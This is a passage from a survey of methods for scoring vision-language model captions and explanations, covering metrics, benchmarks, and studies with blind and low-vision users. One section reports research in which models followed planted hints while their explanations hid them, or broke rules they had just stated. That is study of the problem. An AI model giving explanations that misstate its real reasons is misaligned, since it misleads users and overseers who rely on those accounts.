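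CLIPScore and CIDEr ranked the models in roughly the reverse of the human order. LongCLIPScore also failed here, although it uses one of the long-text versions of CLIP that did well in *MONET*. *MONET* mixed short and long captions, and people preferred the longer ones. Long-text CLIP can probably tell a detailed caption from a brief one, but not a good detailed caption from a bad one.

Always choosing the longer caption agreed with people more often than any method except a VLM judge. It still ranked the models less accurately than METEOR and VDC-Score, because its errors always favour the same wordy models and so don't cancel out over many comparisons as random errors would. On average, the win rates METEOR gave models differed from the human ones by 8.2 percentage points, and GPT-4o's differed by 4.4 points.

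As in MMHE, GPT-4o judged some of its own captions. It agreed with people 74.0% of the time on pairs of models far apart in the ranking, but only 55.7% of the time on the closest pairs, where a second person agreed 62.0% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues turned this judge into CapArena-Auto, which compares a new model's captions of 600 images with those of three fixed models for about $4. The comparison of methods included only one that checks a list of separate facts, VDC-Score, and left out DCScore, so it doesn't settle whether checking claims or asking for an overall verdict works better.

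### VELA: separate scores for long captions

Like HarmonicEval, *VELA* scores each criterion separately. It comes with LongCap-Arena, a dataset of 32,246 human ratings of long captions for 7,805 images. Annotators rated each caption from 1 to 5 for descriptiveness (how much detail it gives), relevance (whether the details are right) or fluency, which here also covers repetition and unnecessary phrases.

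VELA learns to predict these ratings. A small language model processes the candidate and the references in one pass, without generating text, while a long-text version of CLIP compares the candidate with the image. A final layer combines the results into three scores. This takes about 0.26 seconds per caption, compared with 1.9 seconds for GPT-4o.

The table gives Kendall's tau-c (times 100) with the average human rating on the two test sets, which together contain 206 captions.

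| Method | Descriptiveness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 24.5 / 27.3 | 18.6 / 22.5 | 25.5 / 24.5 |
| GPT-4o, without references | 54.1 / 43.6 | 36.8 / 37.3 | 20.9 / 25.2 |
| VELA | 56.4 / 54.0 | 40.0 / 52.3 | 57.4 / 39.0 |
| One person | 56.1 / 48.9 | 46.6 / 52.6 | 24.5 / 24.4 |

For the last row, the researchers compared ratings from six new raters, three for each test set, with the original averages. Agreement on fluency was poor. The paper's text gives slightly different fluency figures, 28.1 and 23.4, but VELA is well ahead with either set of figures.

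This doesn't mean VELA judges English better than people do. It trained on thousands of ratings from the same pool of annotators, so it could learn their habits, such as how many points they took off for repetition, while a new rater had only the guidelines. Ties also affect the comparison. With tau-b, which adjusts for ties, people reached 32.1 and 31.1 on fluency, and GPT-4o (39.3) slightly beat VELA (38.7) on the second test set.

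VELA relies heavily on its references. Removing the image comparison lowered its relevance scores by only 4.2 and 2.8 points. Twelve of its 25 largest errors came from references that lacked detail or accuracy.

### Rigel: images and video

Rigel, the metric from Koyama and colleagues that replaces a VLM's usual output with five ratings, also scores video captions. The researchers trained it on 14,802 human ratings they collected for 5,637 video captions. Annotators considered descriptiveness, relevance and fluency but gave one overall rating, so Rigel also gives one score.

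Rigel's best evidence on longer text comes from ActivityNet-Fact, which tests whether video captions are factually consistent. Without references, Rigel's Pearson correlation with human judgments of whole paragraphs was 63.6, against 48.8 for G-VEval. On a similar set of cooking videos, G-VEval scored slightly higher, at 55.8 to Rigel's 55.0. Rigel's image tests use the usual short-caption sets, so they give little evidence of how well it judges paragraphs.

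Rigel can also miss a small but important error. One caption misread "crepes" on a sign as "cremes" and left out the background. People gave the caption 0.42 out of 1, Rigel gave it 0.78, and G-VEval and FLEUR both gave it 0.83.

### What a list of claims leaves out

Precision and recall stay the same if someone shuffles a caption's sentences, so they can't measure whether it starts with the main subject. Most methods also count every claim equally. In one of CapArena's examples, GPT-4o-mini described a row of painted tomato slices as "five artistic shields". The caption could be right about their red colour, the grass and the white fence and still mislead the reader about what the picture shows.

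Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, added position to claim checking. They split captions from six models into quarters and labelled each sentence by whether it supported a claim in the reference, contradicted one or matched none. These are the average shares, with more weight on sentences about fine details:

| Sentences | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
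| Supported by the reference | 53% | 33% |
| Contradicted by the reference | 37% | 39% |
| Matching no claim | 10% | 28% |

Contradictions were most common in the middle of the captions, at about 47%, where the models tried to add finer details. The last quarter had more sentences such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant", which are too vague to be wrong. Some of the unmatched sentences may be true details that the reference left out.

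Readability needs a separate rating. *BalCapRL* (2026) trains captioning models with claim precision and recall, but also has a judge rate clarity and natural phrasing, instructing it that a caption should not read like a list of facts.

Length is the easiest of these qualities to measure, but claim scores mostly don't reflect it. Qwen3.5-4B, which had the highest judged precision of the 14 models, wrote captions averaging 5,229 characters, often starting with a preamble about what the user wanted. InternVL3.5-4B's captions averaged 752 characters. Qwen's captions were seven times as long but made only 1.35 times as many claims. In an example from *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), captions from three methods differ greatly in length, but each answers the same 20 of 23 questions about the image.

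During training, Hu and colleagues set a length budget that grows with the number of claims in the reference, and penalize only the characters beyond it. A metric could do the same when a reference exists, but for a new image without one, someone still has to decide how much the caption should cover.

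## How can the quality of an explanation be measured?

Like a long caption, an explanation makes claims about an image, but it also has to support an answer. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) showed a VLM a photograph of a building with a clock and asked, "What period of the day does this photo reflect?" The model chose "noon" from four options. Its explanation mentioned the clock but not the time on it, and claimed that the shadows showed the sun at its peak. The explanation was fluent and sounded sensible, but the right answer was "afternoon".

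Judging such a text involves three separate questions:

- Does it read well?
- Does it match the image?
- Does it support this answer over the others?

A judge can rate an explanation's readability without seeing the image. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) reports that a judge model's scores for comprehensibility held up when the judge lacked part of the visual evidence, but its scores for groundedness and freedom from hallucination did not. In *VisExMEM* (2026), people read explanations of why a caption fits or doesn't fit an image and rate correctness, visual grounding, clarity and usefulness separately. They also mark whether each explanation contains any unsupported statement.

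Keeping the questions apart matters because good writing makes wrong answers more convincing, even to AI judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 to 13.8 percentage points less often when an ordinary, plausible explanation came with them.

### Measures from text-only research

Before 2025, researchers mostly scored explanations without any image. Three measures were common:

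- Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer.
- Informativeness is how much relevant information it adds beyond restating the question and the answer.
- Plausibility is how well it agrees with common sense.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a small language model as the observer. The observer guesses the tested model's answer with and without the explanation, and the gain in accuracy is the explanation's contribution. Many explanations simply state the answer, so the method computes the gain separately for explanations that give the answer away and for those that don't, then averages the two. If 80 explanations give the answer away and raise the observer's accuracy by 25 points, while 20 others raise it by 5, the score is 15 points, although the average over all 100 explanations is 21.

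Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare an explanation with an empty one, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for a question about where to keep mushrooms. One model estimates the probability of the answer from the empty text, and another estimates it with the real explanation added. The score is the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. If the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A score of 0 means the explanation added nothing, and a negative score means it pointed to a different answer.

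These measures don't test whether the answer is right, so an explanation for a wrong answer can score highly if it supports that answer with new information.

He and colleagues used simpler versions of simulatability, informativeness and plausibility. Their simulatability score is the probability that the explanation implies the answer, estimated by an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Their informativeness score is 1 if the explanation contains anything new and 0 otherwise. For plausibility, they used Vera, a model that rates statements against common sense. The noon explanation scored 0.98 for simulatability, 1.00 for informativeness and 0.88 for plausibility.

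### Visual Fidelity

He and colleagues proposed Visual Fidelity to measure whether an explanation matches the image. It checks claims much as caption scores do:

1. GPT-4o reads the question, the answer and the explanation. It writes yes/no questions about the visible details that the explanation mentions, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail.
2. A checking model, also GPT-4o by default, looks at the image and answers each question.
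3. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

The noon explanation scored 0.50 because the checker confirmed half of its details. The questions cover only visible details. If an explanation claims that a cyclist wears a helmet to avoid injury, GPT-4o should generate a question about the helmet but not about the cyclist's motive.

Three experts examined 210 of these questions and judged that 95.2% were properly based on the explanation and image. The checker's answers were right 95.0% of the time.

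### Contrastiveness

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives:

1. GPT-4o masks every answer option wherever it appears in the explanation, so that the word "noon" itself can't count as evidence for noon.
2. A language model turns the question and each option into a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon."
3. The entailment model estimates the probability that the masked explanation implies each statement.
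4. The score is the probability for the chosen answer divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the options.

For the noon explanation, the probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning. The probability for dawn must have been close to zero, because the Contrastiveness score is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57. Simulatability was also 0.98, so Contrastiveness is lower almost entirely because the explanation supports "afternoon" as well. Multiplying Visual Fidelity by Contrastiveness gives 0.50 × 0.57, or about 0.29.

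Because Contrastiveness is a ratio, an explanation that only weakly supports the chosen answer can still score high. If an explanation implies the chosen answer with probability 0.02 and each of three other answers with probability 0.001, it scores 0.87.

People find Contrastiveness harder to judge than Visual Fidelity. When two experts rated 100 explanations as good or bad on each quality, their agreement with each other (Cohen's kappa) was 0.68 for Visual Fidelity and 0.46 for Contrastiveness. Their agreement with the automatic scores was about 0.50 for Visual Fidelity and 0.39 to 0.44 for Contrastiveness.

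### Do the scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

He and colleagues tested the scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets: A-OKVQA, VizWiz (photographs and questions from blind people) and MMMU-Pro (hard questions from many academic subjects). LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o answered the questions and explained their answers.

Discriminability is the average score for explanations of right answers minus the average for explanations of wrong ones. Expected calibration error measures how far scores are from the actual share of right answers. It is 0 when the two match at every score level, so that explanations scoring 0.8, for example, accompany right answers 80% of the time. The table shows averages over the three models.

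| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Overall discriminability | Overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Informativeness | 0.017 | −0.009 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Plausibility | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.254 |
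| Average of the two | 0.187 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| Product of the two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 | 0.234 |

The product separated right from wrong answers best, mostly because of A-OKVQA. Taken singly, the new scores were only slightly better than simulatability.

Calibration error can make a useless score look good. For Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA, informativeness had a calibration error of 0.152, about the same as the 0.154 for the product. But Qwen2.5-VL answered 84.8% of the questions correctly, so giving every explanation a score of 1 would produce the same error of 0.152. Informativeness did almost exactly that, and its discriminability was 0.000.

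The scores failed for GPT-4o on VizWiz, where explanations of "wrong" answers scored higher on average than explanations of right ones (discriminability was −0.097 for Contrastiveness and −0.082 for the product). He and colleagues mainly blame the reference answers. For a photograph of a Windows installation screen, GPT-4o answered "set up windows", the title on the screen, but the references were answers such as "windows 7 home premium". An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong answers with Visual Fidelity above 0.9 and found that 12 were valid, compared with 5 of 20 for Qwen2.5-VL and 3 of 20 for LLaVA-1.5.

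This probably explains much of the failure. Random errors in the references would only push discriminability towards zero. But GPT-4o seems to have lost credit for being more specific than the references, and if its specific answers came with better explanations, discriminability could fall below zero. The negative values could also be partly due to chance. Neither is statistically significant, and because GPT-4o was right on 84% of the questions, the average for wrong answers comes from only about 80 explanations.

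Using a model's own confidence as the signal can take less compute. For LLaVA-1.5 on A-OKVQA, the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer was better calibrated than the product, with a calibration error of 0.046 against 0.164, but the product had higher discriminability (0.320 against 0.252). On the harder MMMU-Pro, the product was better calibrated, with an error of 0.144 against 0.356 for the model's confidence.

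### How much depends on the wrong options

Contrastiveness needs a list of options, and most real questions don't have one. For VizWiz, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers per question. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues replaced the original A-OKVQA options with generated ones:

| Model | Discriminability, original options | Discriminability, generated options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.248 | 0.111 |
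| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.283 | 0.158 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.243 | 0.112 |

About half of the effect disappeared, although the models' answers and explanations were the same. The researchers attribute this to the generated options being closer in meaning to the right answer, which makes the test harder. Some may be too close. For a question about the coating on a cake, the right answer was "frosting", and the original wrong options were "polish", "paint" and "varnish". One of the generated options was "buttercream", which is a kind of frosting, so a good explanation would support both answers.

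The prompt for generating wrong options also includes the right answer, which nobody has when a user asks a new question. An assistant in everyday use would have to generate alternatives to its own answer, and He and colleagues did not test this on open questions.

### Where both scores can mislead

Masking the answers in an explanation can remove the evidence. In a VizWiz example, a model correctly answered that a pair of pants was pink and explained that the man was wearing pink pajamas. The explanation scored 1.00 on Visual Fidelity but only 0.073 on Contrastiveness, because nothing in the sentence indicated the colour once "pink" was masked.

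Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, found the same problem and several others when they built a tool for inspecting the scores. They added a third score, Concept Attribution, for details that an explanation omits. A model lists the visual concepts relevant to the question, and the score is the share that the explanation mentions. All three of these answers from Qwen2.5-VL were wrong:

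| Wrong answer | Concept Attribution | Visual Fidelity | Contrastiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two solutions have the same concentration | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A black shirt is white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| A cow and a sheep have a symbiotic relationship (the reference answer was competitive) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The explanation about the solutions has a product of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness of 0.75, which would pass most quality filters. The model had to compare the number of particles in equal volumes, and its explanation could describe most visible details correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

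The explanation for the cow and sheep got full marks for Concept Attribution because it named both animals, but naming them doesn't help decide how they relate. Its Visual Fidelity score was low partly because the checker cannot confirm a relationship between animals from their appearance. This metric would therefore also penalize a good explanation that relies on background knowledge.

Sixteen people with machine-learning experience, mostly PhD students, spent ten minutes searching for such problems with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style version. They flagged an average of 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. Hossain and colleagues did not check independently whether the flagged examples were real errors.

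### Do the scores help people who cannot see the image?

He and colleagues recruited 30 people for each version of a screen that showed a question, LLaVA-1.5's answer and its explanation, but not the image. Most versions also showed a score. Each person judged ten answers as correct or incorrect, or chose "unsure". Half of the answers were wrong, which the participants didn't know. They gained ten cents for each right judgment and lost ten for each wrong one. These are the results on A-OKVQA, in percent:

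| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1 | 60.7 | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Random number | 59.9 | 50.7 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Visual Fidelity | 62.9 | 58.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1 | 56.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Both scores | 66.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Product of the two | 70.2 | 45.3 | 8.7 | 9.3 |

Accuracy leaves out the "unsure" responses. The product raised it by 11.1 points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points.

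Showing people a random number accounts for 10 of those 15.4 points, because it made them more cautious in general. They chose "unsure" more often and rejected more right answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. The gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence for the product than the drop in false belief. The product also led people to reject a smaller share of right answers, which a general increase in caution would not do.

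People seem to have used the number without relying on its meaning. Accuracy was 70.2% when the screen presented the product as a general confidence score, 67.5% when the same numbers appeared under the label for Visual Fidelity, and 68.5% under the label for Contrastiveness. These differences are within the margin of error. A list of the details that the checker had or hadn't confirmed led to higher accuracy than the Visual Fidelity number (68.6% against 62.9%). On VizWiz, accuracy was 59.4% with no score, 64.7% with the Visual Fidelity number and 69.1% with the list.

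He and colleagues also report that calibration error explains about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. But this estimate uses only four data points, one for each kind of score, all shown under the same label. With so few points, a relationship that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

A second study gives weaker support. The same people judged each answer three times: with the answer alone, after reading the explanation, and after also seeing a score or description. In most versions, the last step changed accuracy by less than four points in either direction. With the Visual Fidelity number, for instance, accuracy went from 63.4% to 63.5%. Accuracy rose more in the two versions that showed both qualities, by 9.4 points with numbers and 6.8 points with descriptions. Scores also made people decide more often, and "unsure" responses fell from 19% to 5% in the Visual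 Fidelity version. This study did not test the product.

### Checking the reasoning step by step

Many newer VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) scores this text sentence by sentence. A judge model labels each sentence as perception (describing the image) or reasoning (drawing a conclusion), then marks whether each perception sentence is faithful to the image. The Unfaithful Perception Rate is the share of perception sentences marked unfaithful.

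Uppaal and colleagues compared four judges with two human annotators on 300 samples. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with the annotators when sorting the sentences (an intraclass correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect) but less on which sentences were faithful (0.69). Asking the judge for written reasons lowered its agreement on faithfulness to 0.65.

On MMVP, a benchmark of small visual differences, the model ThinkLite-VL had an Unfaithful Perception Rate of 8.4% but answered only 35.0% of the questions correctly. Even at a low rate, errors accumulate over a long response, as they do in a long caption. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributed 55% of a similar model's wrong answers to perception errors and 33% to faulty logic, and found that the model's attention to the image declined as its reasoning grew longer.

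Uppaal and colleagues then had another model flag unfaithful sentences and made ThinkLite-VL rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the rate fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so more faithful descriptions of the image don't guarantee better answers. The Claude result could be slightly inflated because a newer Claude model did the scoring.

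### Is the stated reason the real one?

None of these scores can show whether an explanation gives the model's actual reason. Hase and colleagues distinguish plausibility (whether an explanation matches what a person would say) from faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer). He and colleagues' models wrote most of their explanations after answering, so even an accurate and contrastive explanation could have been made up afterwards to justify the answer.

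Researchers can test an explanation indirectly by comparing what a model says with what it does. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of an object's pixels must be a colour for the object to count as that colour, then showed them partly coloured line drawings. GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50% and noted that one apple was mostly white, but still called it red. It broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases with objects that have a typical colour, even though it could estimate the coloured share accurately. Models broke their rules less often for plain shapes, so knowledge of an object's typical colour probably overrode the stated rule.

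People also broke their stated rules when about half of an object was coloured. Their judgments were consistent with a lower threshold and didn't depend on the type of object, so Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to people, with a gap of 5 points between objects and shapes, compared with 25 to 32 points for the other four models.

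Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, planted misleading hints and checked whether Qwen2.5-VL's explanations mentioned them. They took 50 pictures of polygons whose colour the model had named correctly and added marks that suggested a wrong answer. The model followed the marks in 44 cases and didn't mention them in 40 of those. When the researchers also added a misleading sentence to the question, the model answered wrongly in 49 cases, and its explanation left out both hints in only 6 of them. The explanations mentioned hints more often even though the answers got worse. Most mentioned only the sentence, and 8 of the 49 mentioned the marks.

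In a comparison on 40 of these pictures, a prompt that asked the model for visual evidence and an acknowledgment of any hints reduced the number of cases where it didn't mention the hint from 6 to 0. But the model still chose the wrong answer in 39 of the 40 cases, the same number as before.

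## Do quality scores reflect what blind and low-vision users need?

A sighted person can usually check a VLM's answer about a photograph by looking at it, but blind people often have only the text. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of AI descriptions of 3D models, notes that blind and low-vision users cannot independently check whether such descriptions are accurate. A score that rewards text for sounding good can therefore harm these users more than anyone else.

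The most detailed evidence comes from VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected seven long answers to each of 600 VizWiz questions, one from a person experienced in describing images and six from VLMs. These 4,200 answers form the VizWiz-LF dataset.

One person asked for the make, model and licence plate of a car. GPT-4V suggested a Chevrolet Corvette, Gemini named a Chevrolet Cavalier and gave a full plate number, and the human describer described a white Chrysler with a blurred plate. All three answers read well, but at most one identified the car correctly.

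All six models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their error rates are out of date. The findings about how people judged the answers are more likely to hold for newer models.

### Eight roles for a sentence

The original VizWiz answers average 1.7 words, compared with 41 for the experts' answers, 73 for GPT-4V's and 16 for Gemini's. To see what the longer answers added, Huh and colleagues sorted the sentences into eight roles. Five of the researchers labelled 180 answers by hand. GPT-4 labelled the rest, and it agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with each other (F1 of 0.74 against 0.79).

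The table gives the percentage of answers that contain each role. The first number is for answerable questions and the second is for the 230 questions that VizWiz marks as unanswerable, usually because the photograph is blurred or misses the object.

| Role | Example | Experts | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the photo | "The image you uploaded appears to be a carton of chocolate soymilk." | 50 / 50 | 61 / 60 | 29 / 15 |
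| Answer | "It expires in September 2015." | 96 / 62 | 72 / 64 | 97 / 87 |
| Answer failure | "The expiration date is not visible in this photo." | 6 / 56 | 38 / 59 | 2 / 14 |
| Auxiliary information | The carton holds 8 fluid ounces | 53 / 45 | 58 / 52 | 16 / 13 |
| Auxiliary failure | The blur hides the nutritional information | 2 / 3 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Explanation | It is probably soymilk, because the picture shows soybeans | 35 / 58 | 69 / 84 | 5 / 11 |
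| Suggestion | A clearer photo would help | 6 / 27 | 35 / 63 | 2 / 7 |
| Miscellaneous | "I'm happy to assist you" | 3 / 7 | 7 / 13 | 1 / 3 |

Gemini mostly gave an answer without explanation, even when the photograph didn't show enough to answer the question. The experts and GPT-4V explained more and said more often that they couldn't answer. GPT-4V said this even for 38% of the answerable questions.

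### How reference metrics penalized the extra sentences

Huh and colleagues scored 360 of the answers from the experts, GPT-4V and Gemini against the short VizWiz references. They scored each answer in full, then scored only the sentences whose role was to answer the question.

| Metric | GPT-4V | Experts | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.04 → 0.19 | 0.06 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.08 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.18 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
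| BERTScore | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| LAVE with GPT-4 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.64 |

The question "What is this?" shows why the ROUGE scores are low. The reference is one word, "blistex", a brand of lip balm. All three answers contain it, so a recall-only version of ROUGE would give each a perfect score. The low scores suggest a version that also counts precision. When ROUGE compares single words, that score is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

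Gemini's eight-word answer, "This is a tube of Blistex lip balm", scores 2/9, or 0.22. GPT-4V's answer has 38 words because it also describes the brand and the sun protection, and it scores 2/39, or 0.05. Its 12-word first sentence alone would score 2/13, or 0.15.

Keeping only the answer sentences removed most of the penalty, but the word-overlap metrics still put Gemini first. LAVE, the language-model judge, put GPT-4V first and Gemini last. It also agreed best with human ratings of correctness, with Pearson correlations of 0.34 to 0.46 depending on the set-up, while no other metric exceeded 0.26. LAVE ran on GPT-4, which may have favoured answers from its own model family, but sighted raters who saw the images also found Gemini's answers less correct.

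When the experts' answers served as longer references for whole answers, LAVE's correlation with correctness rose from 0.34 to 0.46, but ROUGE's fell from 0.15 to 0.05. GPT-4V's ROUGE score still rose from 0.04 to 0.22.

### How much detail do users want?

Huh and colleagues first asked eight blind or low-vision people to compare the short VizWiz answers with the experts' long ones. Participants preferred the long answer in 75% of comparisons and rated it higher for relevance, helpfulness, plausibility and fluency. They tended to prefer the short answer when the question was about one attribute, such as the colour of a T-shirt. It is unclear whether they preferred the long answers for their length or for the care taken in writing them, because the experts spent nearly four minutes on each answer and the original crowd workers about 36 seconds.

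In the main study, 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people ranked and rated long answers from the experts, GPT-4V and Gemini. Some of the sighted raters saw the photograph, and some of the blind raters heard a short description of it. They rated four qualities on a three-point scale:

- Relevance is how well the answer keeps to the question.
- Helpfulness is how useful it is to someone who can't see the image.
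- Plausibility is how likely it seems to be correct. Sighted raters with the photograph rated correctness instead.
- Fluency is how clearly it conveys the information.

Every group ranked the experts' and GPT-4V's answers above Gemini's overall, often because they contained more information. But the blind raters preferred Gemini's shorter answers for relevance. They had little use for a description of a shirt's surroundings when the question was about its colour. They also found GPT-4V's remarks about blurry photographs repetitive, unless the blur was the reason it couldn't answer.

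Long answers were rated more relevant in the first study and less relevant in the second, probably because the studies compared different lengths. One or two words were too few in the survey, and GPT-4V's 73 words were more than people wanted in the main study. Gemini's answers averaged 16 words, or about one sentence.

### Plausible answers and correct ones

Blind raters gave all three sources high marks for plausibility, averaging 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sighted raters who could see the photographs rated Gemini's answers clearly lower for correctness, because many contained false information.

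In interviews, the blind raters said that detail made an answer seem more correct and doubt made it seem less correct. Gemini rarely expressed doubt, so the raters trusted its answers even though the answers were brief. For a blurred photograph of a package of non-dairy cheese, Gemini gave an expiry date of "06 05 2023". The expert wrote that the date wasn't visible, and GPT-4V asked for a clearer picture. A plausibility rating would probably favour Gemini's answer, even though it is the dangerous one to rely on.

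Plausibility ratings from sighted people who haven't seen the image are not a good substitute either. The blind raters found wrong answers more plausible and unneeded details less relevant than these sighted raters did.

### Declining to answer

For the cheese, the best answer is to admit that the date is unreadable. Huh and colleagues therefore treat abstaining as a separate quality. An answer counts as abstaining if at least one of its sentences has the answer-failure role. Precision is the share of abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

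They tested each model with its default prompt, then with an instruction that explains what makes a question unanswerable and asks the model to abstain in such cases.

| Source | Abstained (%) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4V | 47 → 56 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.82 → 0.88 |
| Gemini | 7 → 30 | 0.78 → 0.65 | 0.14 → 0.51 |
| LLaVA | 7 → 41 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.14 → 0.74 |
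| Qwen-VL-Chat | 23 → 50 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.42 → 0.84 |
| BLIP-2 | 11 → 47 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 6 → 52 | 0.63 → 0.53 | 0.10 → 0.72 |

The instruction helped the models that had almost never abstained. LLaVA's recall rose from 0.14 to 0.74, while its precision fell only from 0.80 to 0.70. GPT-4V already abstained often, and the instruction made it abstain on about 54 more questions, only about 15 of them unanswerable. Having the models review their own answers, or choosing the most common of five answers, did not improve the results further.

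The experts' low recall shows a weakness in the test. The test takes its labels from the majority of the quick crowd answers, and the experts answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had marked unanswerable. For example, when an expert read out the visible spice labels in a photograph of a spice cabinet, including celery salt and oregano, the measure counted the answer as a failure to abstain.

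The measure also counts very different replies as abstentions. One is an answer that guesses "pasta sauce" from the colour and adds that the label is illegible. Another is GPT-4V's reply to a question about an expiry date, "Sorry, I can't provide help with that request." The first gives the user some useful information, while the second doesn't even tell the user whether the photograph was the problem.

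*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that when an AI tool made a low-stakes mistake, people often blamed their own camera angle or lighting. Without specific feedback, they could not tell a bad photograph from a bad prediction. A better score for abstaining would check whether the reply explains why the model did not answer and says what to do next. The explanation and suggestion roles could help to measure this.

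### Trust in everyday use

A later study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, measured the gap between trust and correctness outside the laboratory. Twenty blind or low-vision people used an app, running on GPT-4o, that described each photograph in one sentence and then answered questions. Over two weeks in late 2024, they made 551 entries and asked 626 questions.

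The first descriptions were nearly always right, and 91.8% contained no invented detail. The replies to questions were much worse, with 22.2% incorrect and the app declining to answer in another 10.8%. Of the replies to questions about text and graphics, 34.6% contained a hallucination. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as giving a medicine dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

Participants nevertheless rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. Only 26 of the 446 completed entries received one of the two lowest trust ratings. Low ratings typically came when the person discovered the error, as when the app misread an airplane seat number and caused confusion during boarding. An answer with an error that nobody noticed, such as a wrong dose, could still have been rated 5.

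User ratings do reflect large improvements. In an earlier diary study by the same group, of an app based on an older captioning model, satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5, and only about a third of the descriptions matched what a person would have said. But ratings don't reflect errors that users cannot detect. All the participants were also experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, so beginners might be more trusting.

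In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind users' conversations with visual question-answering tools, participants cross-checked descriptions with other AI tools and wanted a sighted person or several tools to confirm medication labels and medical reports. They checked the tools' reading of text less often than descriptions or the location of objects. If GPT-4o's errors in the diary study are typical, text reading is one of the areas where people most need to check.

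The same problem arises with documents. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for scientific documents, recommends considering perceived helpfulness, correctness and ease of checking separately. The system links its answers to source records, but the paper notes that a link doesn't prove an answer is correct, and that only user testing can show whether blind readers can practically use the links to check answers.

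### Whose preferences do the metrics match?

Kapur and Kreiss (2024), in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences*, found that scores from standard reference-based metrics correlate more strongly with sighted people's ratings of image descriptions than with those of blind and low-vision people. Description length, the context in which the image appears and the number of references all seem to affect the gap.

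Walking directions have requirements that general caption metrics don't cover. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, had six blind or low-vision people rate VLM answers to requests such as entering a particular shop. The participants wanted a brief overview followed by specific instructions that included directions and gave distances in metres or steps. They disliked generic warnings to watch out for cars. They still disagreed about how much detail to include after the researchers rewrote the answers to suit their feedback.

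Kim and colleagues considered it unsafe and impractical to collect thousands of ratings from blind people, so they turned the blind participants' feedback into seven criteria that sighted people can check against a photograph: direction, distance, safety, hallucination, sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. They left out fear, which the participants had rated, because sighted annotators can't judge it for them. They then trained VL-Guide-S, a scorer that predicts a rating for each criterion.

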